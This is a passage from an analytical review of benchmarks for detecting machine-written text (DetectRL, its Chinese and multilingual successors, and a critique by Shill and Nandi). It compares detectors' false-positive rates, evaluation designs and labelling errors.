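| Detector | Machine: unaltered | Machine: polished | Machine: back-translated | Machine: character errors | Human: polished | Human: DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 73 | 60 | 9 | 25 | 14 | 8 |
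| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 65 | 48 | 7 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Lastde | 56 | 31 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Log-rank | 46 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Log-likelihood | 42 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| RADAR | 41 | 33 | 43 | 29 | 9 | 12 |
| RoBERTa | 17 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Even on unaltered text, detectors look much weaker by these figures than by AUROC. Log-likelihood and Fast-DetectGPT have almost the same AUROC, 0.91 and 0.90, but at a 1% false-positive rate Log-likelihood catches 42% of machine-written texts and Fast-DetectGPT catches 65%. RADAR has a higher AUROC than either, 0.92, but catches 41%.

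No detector flagged more than about 1% of the human texts after character, word or sentence-level perturbation, so typing errors pose little danger to human writers here. Polishing by an LLM raised the share flagged from about 1% to between 5% and 14%, and it is probably the most common of these alterations in ordinary writing. DetectRL labels all of these polished texts human, but whether flagging one is a false accusation depends partly on how much of the wording the LLM supplied.

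Text length can also affect how often a detector flags human text, but DetectRL's length tests do not report false-positive rates. When Shill and Nandi cut texts from the RAID benchmark to 50 words, RADAR caught 74% of machine texts instead of 24%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length. Binoculars was stable at every length they tried.

### What changes when both classes are altered

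Shill and Nandi tested detectors against six attacks from DetectRL and one they added, giving 63 pairs of detector and attack. Under one-sided evaluation, AUROC was higher than on unaltered text in 17 pairs, and 13 of these gains were statistically significant. Seven of the 13 came from DIPPER, five from the added attack and one from back-translation. Under two-sided evaluation, no pair showed a gain and 54 showed a significant loss. On RAID, AUROC rose in 22 of 99 pairs under one-sided evaluation and in none under two-sided evaluation. Shill and Nandi also confirm that RAID's human texts underwent the same attacks as its machine texts.

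The clearest case among DetectRL's own alterations is RADAR under back-translation. Its AUROC on unaltered text is 0.921. This rose to 0.956 when Shill and Nandi compared back-translated machine text with untouched human text, but fell to 0.554, close to chance, when they back-translated the human text as well. At the fixed threshold, RADAR flagged 43% of the back-translated machine texts and 37% of the back-translated human ones. If a teacher received equal numbers of each, only about 54% of the flagged texts would be machine-written. RADAR seems to respond largely to the traces of translation, which raised its score and made it look robust when only the machine text had been translated.

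For perturbation, however, detectors usually score much higher under two-sided evaluation than under one-sided evaluation. In the table below, the first three columns of AUROC scores come from Wu and colleagues and the last two from Shill and Nandi, whose ranges cover the three types of perturbation.

| Detector | Neither altered | Machine only | Human only | Neither altered (second study) | Both altered |
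|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 89.25 | 35.51 | 99.53 | 91 | 88–90 |
| Log-rank | 89.25 | 37.71 | 99.49 | 91 | 88–90 |
| Binoculars | 94.75 | 76.89 | 98.26 | 96 | 86–89 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 79.56 | 49.56 | 84.43 | 90 | 80–83 |

This strongly supports the simple explanation of Task 4. Misspelling one class moves log-likelihood's AUROC to one extreme or the other, while misspelling both leaves it almost unchanged. The two studies used different samples and, for Fast-DetectGPT, different settings, but those differences can't explain such a large contrast for log-likelihood and log-rank. Back-translation has a similar effect on these detectors. Log-likelihood scores 0.25 when only the machine text is back-translated and 0.85 when both classes are. Many of the 54 significant losses are therefore small, and some of the worst one-sided results in DetectRL reflect the choice to alter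 only one class more than an inability to distinguish human from machine text.

The right comparison depends on who alters their text. If only people trying to disguise machine text do so, the one-sided measure is appropriate, and a detector that fails it is easy to evade. But typing errors, translation and grammar correction are common among honest writers too, which is a reason to use the two-sided measure. Real collections will usually contain both altered and unaltered text from both humans and machines. Shill and Nandi also report the share of each of these four kinds that a fixed threshold flags, which covers any mixture without requiring a choice between the two measures.

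### Invisible characters

Shill and Nandi's most dramatic result comes from an alteration that is not part of DetectRL. They used RAID's method to insert zero-width characters, which readers cannot see but language models process as extra tokens, into DetectRL's texts. Log-likelihood and log-rank then flagged all 1,440 human texts as AI-written. Lastde flagged 68% and Binoculars 31%, while RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier flagged almost none. Log-likelihood's one-sided AUROC was 1.00, apparently a perfect score, but its two-sided AUROC was 0.71.

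A detector that does better on ordinary text can wrongly flag more altered human text. Running Fast-DetectGPT with the larger Falcon-7B models its developers recommend raised its AUROC on unaltered DetectRL texts from 0.902 to 0.942, but also raised the share of human texts it flagged in the zero-width condition from 1% to 99%.

Shill and Nandi say that human text routinely picks up invisible characters, but they do not measure how often. The problem is easy to fix by deleting the characters before running the detector, which restored 97% of RAID's affected texts exactly and brought log-likelihood's false-positive rate on them from 98.5% back to 1.0%. Cleaning worked less well on DetectRL's sentence-level perturbation, which combines look-alike letters with word swaps and which Shill and Nandi appear to list as a homoglyph attack. Detection returned to only 16–91% of its normal level, depending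 on the detector. Among the alterations that DetectRL itself contains, the highest false-positive rate in Shill and Nandi's tests is RADAR's 37%.

### The mislabelled records

Shill and Nandi sampled from DetectRL's source corpus because they had found wrong labels in some of the benchmark's ready-made training and test sets. In one test set, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contain machine text, as do 10,847 of 32,574 in the matching training set. Shill and Nandi traced the affected records back to the source corpus, compared the texts' three-character sequences, and found that the labels in the corpus are correct, so the error must have occurred when Wu and colleagues assembled the sets.

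Shill and Nandi do not name the two sets, but the record counts point to either the paraphrase set or the perturbation set of DetectRL's Task 4. Together the two sets hold 33,582 records labelled human, 18 fewer than the 33,600 altered human texts that DetectRL has for each of those conditions. Each condition combines three methods in equal parts, so taking the texts for one method from the machine column by mistake would produce the mislabelled third.

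Such an error limits the score that even a perfect detector can reach. Two-thirds of the texts labelled human really are human, and the detector ranks every machine text above them. The other third is machine text. If it resembles the rest of the machine text, the detector can do no better than chance on those pairs:

AUROC = ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · ½ = ⅚ ≈ 83%

The detector would also appear to wrongly flag a third of human texts. If the two classes were the same size, its precision would be 75% and its F1 about 86%.

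All four supervised detectors have an AUROC above 99.9 on perturbed human text. This could mean that the perturbation set has correct labels, but the classifiers could also have learned to tell mislabelled texts from the others. If any mislabelled texts were perturbed machine texts, their misspellings would distinguish them from the unaltered machine texts in Task 4, and a classifier trained on the same wrong labels would learn to call them human. Even Rank, which does not learn from labels, would classify most of them as human.

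The paraphrase scores are more suggestive of mislabelling. The four supervised detectors score between 81.93 and 89.82, on either side of the 83% limit, though they averaged 98.67 on paraphrased machine text in Task 1. RoBERTa-base's 89.82 is above the limit, but it could have reached that score by partly learning to tell paraphrased machine text from unaltered machine text. If it ranked all the correctly labelled pairs correctly, it would have needed to rank about 69% of the mislabelled ones as their labels required. The paraphrase set is therefore the more likely of the two to be defective, but this is a guess, because polishing also makes correctly labelled human text look more machine-like, as the fixed-threshold results show.

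If the guess is right, the drop from 99.42 to 86.95 under paraphrase may be largely an artefact. That drop was the one serious weakness of supervised detectors in Task 4. The leaderboard would barely change, because paraphrase is only one of four conditions in two of the 13 columns. Perfect scores on paraphrased human text would raise RoBERTa-base's overall average by less than 0.6 points.

Shill and Nandi mention no reply or correction from Wu and colleagues. The front page of Wu and colleagues' repository had no correction notice in December 2024, but that was almost two years before the critique appeared. Anyone using the ready-made sets can check them against the source corpus, as Shill and Nandi did.

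Even correctly labelled machine texts can be problematic. *Reprocessed DetectRL Dataset*, a page about a cleaned version of the benchmark, describes simple giveaways in 98.5% of the Claude texts. Some begin with a phrase such as "Sure! Here is the academic article abstract:", and in others the model refuses the request. Detectors trained on these texts used the giveaways as shortcuts. This may partly explain why RoBERTa-base scores 99.98 on Claude-instant while Binoculars, which was not trained on such openings, scores 55.15. Shill and Nandi, who also noticed the chatty openings, point out that no human text begins this way, so their false-positive rates are unaffected, but the openings could still affect the share of machine texts that a detector catches.

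## The Chinese and multilingual versions, and a third label for AI-edited text

DetectRL covers only English, and it labels every text either human or machine, even when both contributed to it. Wu's research group has since extended the benchmark to Chinese and then to eight languages, and added a third label for human text that an LLM has edited.

### DetectRL-ZH and the 2025 competition

NLP2CT, the group's laboratory at the University of Macau, built a Chinese version called DetectRL-ZH for a competition at NLPCC, a conference on Chinese language processing. The rules in NLP2CT's *NLPCC2025 Shared-Task 1* (2025) limited training to 8,100 human and 24,300 machine texts. These were reviews, news articles and scientific abstracts, and GPT-4o, GLM-4-Flash and Qwen-Turbo wrote the machine texts. The 11,000 test texts were stories, half of them written by DeepSeek-V3. The training set contained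 no altered texts, and teams did not know how the organisers would alter the test texts. Detectors therefore faced an unfamiliar domain, generator and set of attacks at once, which is closer to ordinary use than DetectRL's Task 1.

The competition used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding machine texts and for finding human texts. This fixes a flaw in the original scoring, which gives a detector 67% on a balanced test set if it flags every text as machine-written. The same detector gets a macro F1 of 33%.

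Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemJudge*, describe the winning system. It combines the votes of 18 detectors and flags a text if

Σ wᵢvᵢ + λd ≥ τ

where vᵢ is 1 if detector i votes machine and −1 if it votes human. The weights wᵢ depend on the type of text, mainly its length. For short texts, a larger language model also looks for signs of back-translation, and its answer d shifts the total. The table compares the system's macro F1 with that of two of its 18 members, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Binoculars.

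| Test texts | EnsemJudge | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Human text mixed in | 99.7 | 99.7 | 48.3 |
| Back-translated | 98.7 | 95.9 | 37.8 |
| Look-alike characters | 99.9 | 99.9 | 34.4 |
| 64 characters long | 95.9 | 45.4 | 83.6 |
| 128 characters long | 97.8 | 84.4 | 88.8 |
| 512 characters long | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

EnsemJudge's official score, the mean over unaltered, attacked and shortened texts, was 99.04. The runner-up among the 22 systems scored 95.71. Much of EnsemJudge's performance comes from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, which matches the full system on four of the seven rows. That model is weak on short text, but Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by training further versions on short excerpts. The best of these scored 94.7 at 64 characters. Other teams' systems also struggled with short texts. One scored 99.97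 on unaltered texts but 44.64 on the shortened ones.

Binoculars falls almost to the level of a detector that gives every text the same label. As in DetectRL's Task 1, the organisers altered only the machine texts, so Shill and Nandi's objection to one-sided tests applies to these results. For example, if signs of translation count towards a machine verdict, as seems likely, then in a test where nobody translated the human texts, the back-translation check can only help. In practice, it could count against people who use a translation tool on their own writing.

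### The 2026 competition

NLP2CT's *NLPCC 2026 Share Task 6* (2026) announced a second competition, this one with three classes: human text, machine text and human text that an LLM has refined. The training set has 20,370 triples of news and academic writing, each with one text from each class. It comes from CUDRT, another group's dataset, which used GPT-4, Qwen, ChatGLM and Baichuan as generators. For the test set, the organisers planned to extend the DetectRL framework to domains and generators that the training set might not cover.

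The training data have faults similar to DetectRL's mislabelled records. About 2,000 samples are human texts repeated with "123" added at the end, and some of the supposedly refined Chinese texts are entirely in English. NLP2CT attributed both problems to CUDRT and left the cleaning to the teams. A classifier trained on the uncleaned data could learn to treat "123" as a sign that a machine was involved.

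### How DetectRL-X works

Wu and colleagues presented DetectRL-X in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. It covers eight languages (English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese) and six domains (academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia, general web text and pages written to rank well in search engines). The human texts all date from before 2022. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max generated the AI texts.

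Each combination of language and domain has 3,000 human texts and 3,000 machine texts, 750 of the latter from each generator, for a total of 144,000 unaltered texts per class. The full dataset holds 24 sets of that size, or 3,456,000 texts: the two unaltered sets, three LLM-edited versions of each, eight attacked versions of the machine texts, and sets at four lengths for each class. Two-thirds of the texts are for training and the rest are for testing.

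In DetectRL-X, an LLM first summarises the human text, and the generator then writes from the summary. The human and generated texts in each pair should therefore be closer in content than in the original benchmark.

Four of the attacks paraphrase the text. One replaces 15% of the tokens with a language model's suggestions, two use models that Wu and colleagues trained to paraphrase, and the fourth uses back-translation. The other four alter 15% of the words by repeating characters, deleting them, swapping in look-alikes or inserting invisible ones. This version omits the original's prompt attacks and data mixing.

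### Who wrote the first draft

The binary task asks whether a text is human or machine. The three-way task adds edited human text. Let r be one of three operations by an LLM: polishing, expanding or condensing. Then

edited human text = r(human text)

machine text = machine text or r(machine text)

So the label depends on who wrote the first draft. Wu and colleagues justify this by saying that people generally accept human writing refined by an LLM, while institutions typically restrict text that an LLM wrote outright.

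The difficulty is that editing can replace most of the wording. The instruction for polishing is to rewrite the text in the model's "own writing style" at the same length, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Mean log-likelihoods show the effect:

| Text | Mean log-likelihood | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −2.24 | 0.42 |
| Human, polished | −1.83 | 0.34 |
| Human, expanded | −1.86 | 0.35 |
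| Human, condensed | −1.83 | 0.34 |
| Machine | −1.83 | 0.34 |

On this measure, polished human text scores almost the same as machine text. The best threshold for separating human from machine text is −2.00. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a detector using that threshold would flag about 69% of machine texts, 69% of polished human texts and 28% of untouched human texts.

This also explains why zero-shot detectors do so badly on the three-way task. Wu and colleagues gave each detector two thresholds and classified text as human if it scored below the first, machine-written if it scored above the second, and edited if it scored in between. But edited text does not score between human and machine text, at least on log-likelihood, so no pair of thresholds can work well.

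Trained classifiers do find a difference. mDeBERTa, a multilingual model that the group fine-tuned for the task, scores 96.81 when training and test texts come from the same mixture. It may be picking up traces of the human draft, such as names and facts that a generator would not have invented. But it may also be learning to recognise Qwen-Max, which could work fairly well because Qwen-Max did all the editing and wrote only a quarter of the machine texts. A test with several editing models would help to separate the two explanations.

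### Scores on the two tasks

DetectRL-X uses two main metrics, both macro-averaged. The first, best F1, uses the threshold with the highest Youden's J on the training set. The second uses the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts in the training set. The table gives best F1 except in the last column. Each average covers eight tests, four of which appear in the table.

| Detector and task | Same mixture | New languages | Paraphrase | Perturbation | Average | Average at 1% FPR |
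|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, binary | 99.95 | 96.62 | 77.32 | 97.92 | 95.58 | 91.31 |
| mDeBERTa, binary | 99.96 | 97.63 | 73.43 | 98.26 | 95.48 | 93.20 |
| Binoculars, binary | 75.87 | 73.65 | 53.48 | 45.62 | 68.17 | 54.18 |
| mDeBERTa, three-way | 96.81 | 76.26 | 85.25 | 97.22 | 87.68 | 81.10 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, three-way | 94.40 | 69.12 | 77.03 | 95.25 | 82.78 | 74.88 |
| Binoculars, three-way | 44.06 | 46.05 | 32.63 | 29.67 | 41.62 | 31.04 |

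XLM-RoBERTa leads the binary ranking, which uses best F1, but mDeBERTa has a higher F1 at the stricter threshold, which is set to flag 1% of human texts in training. On these figures, mDeBERTa is the better choice for anyone worried about false accusations. Binoculars scores 14 points lower at the stricter threshold than on best F1. Even at that threshold, F1 measures false accusations only indirectly, because it also counts missed AI texts, and the threshold can flag more than 1% of human texts in a new domain or language.

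Not all the binary scores can be macro averages. Revise-Detect has a best F1 of 82.40 on the ordinary mixture but 0.00 at the 1% threshold. A macro F1 of zero would mean that it got every text wrong, human or machine. The 0.00 makes sense only as an F1 for machine text alone, at a threshold that flagged none of it, so Revise-Detect's scores are not comparable with the others.

Testing mDeBERTa in a new language hardly affects its score on the binary task but lowers its score on the three-way task by about 20 points. The true loss is slightly larger, because the 76.26 average appears to include tests in the training language, and without them it is about 73.6. The training language matters a great deal. mDeBERTa averages about 84 on the other seven languages after training on Portuguese, but only 53 after training on Chinese. Short texts are also much harder to classify with three classes.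 At 64 tokens, mDeBERTa scores about 96 on the binary task and 66 on the three-way task, but its three-way score reaches 97 at 512 tokens.

### Why paraphrase does more damage here

XLM-RoBERTa does poorly on paraphrased text, with a binary score of 77.32. If it flags almost no human text, it misses more than 40% of the paraphrased machine texts. The supervised detectors in the original benchmark, however, withstood paraphrase.

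Those detectors had trained on paraphrased text, but this explains only part of the gap, since RoBERTa-base still had an F1 of 94.91 without such training. Judging by the earlier results, the DetectRL-X classifiers should have scored much higher than 77.32 even if they had never seen a paraphrase.

Both classifiers were probably trained on altered text of some kind. Wu and colleagues don't specify the training texts for the paraphrase and perturbation tests, but in the three-way task both classifiers score higher on perturbed text than on the ordinary mixture. That would be strange for a classifier trained on clean text, given how badly perturbation hurt such a classifier in the original benchmark. The group may have trained on one alteration at a time and tested on all of them, as it did with languages. The paraphrase score would then average results for paraphrasers that were in the training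 data and ones that weren't.

The paraphrasers are probably the larger cause. The group trained two of the four on 192,000 pairs of machine and human texts, apparently to make machine text read more like human text, which none of the original paraphrase methods aimed to do. One of these two, based on the translation-style model mT5, was the hardest of the eight attacks to detect, with an average best F1 of 39 across four detectors. Back-translation, the hardest condition for zero-shot detectors in the original, was the easiest here at 58.

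Paraphrasing with mT5 lowers the mean log-likelihood of machine text from −1.83 to −4.20, more than four standard deviations below the human mean. The paraphrased text is far less predictable than human writing, and some of it may be garbled. Wu and colleagues' figures therefore seem to contradict their claim that the paraphrases mimic the statistics of human writing. A zero-shot detector labels the paraphrases human only because it labels all improbable text human. The original finding that supervised detectors withstand paraphrasing seems to hold for general-purpose rewording, but not for every paraphraser.

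mDeBERTa's higher paraphrase score on the three-way task, 85.25 against 73.43, does not mean that a third label makes detectors more robust. Only machine text is paraphrased in either task, and with three classes there are two unaltered ones to hold up the average.

### What the new version repairs and what it keeps

DetectRL-X addresses several criticisms of the original. It has a metric tied to a low false-positive rate, newer generators, equal numbers of texts for every language and domain, and a label for AI-edited text, a common kind of mixed authorship. Its table of earlier benchmarks now includes RAID. However, it drops data mixing, so it does not cover texts in which a person and a model each wrote some of the sentences.

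DetectRL-X keeps the one-sided design, applying all eight attacks only to machine text, and has no equivalent of the original Task 4. The only altered human texts are the LLM-edited ones and excerpts of different lengths. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often a detector wrongly flags text by people who make typing errors or use a translator. For example, it adds invisible characters to machine text but not to human text, where Shill and Nandi found that such characters made two detectors flag everything.

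The generators are also getting old. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024 and the Qwen-Max version from January 2025, and all four models are older than the leading models of late 2026. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may be harder to detect. XLM-RoBERTa still scores 99.19 on the binary task when tested on a generator it was not trained on, but that generator is from the same period as the ones it was trained on, so the result is limited evidence that it would detect newer models. None of the four generators is a Claude model, although Claude-instant was by far the hardest generator for zero-shot detectors in the original benchmark.
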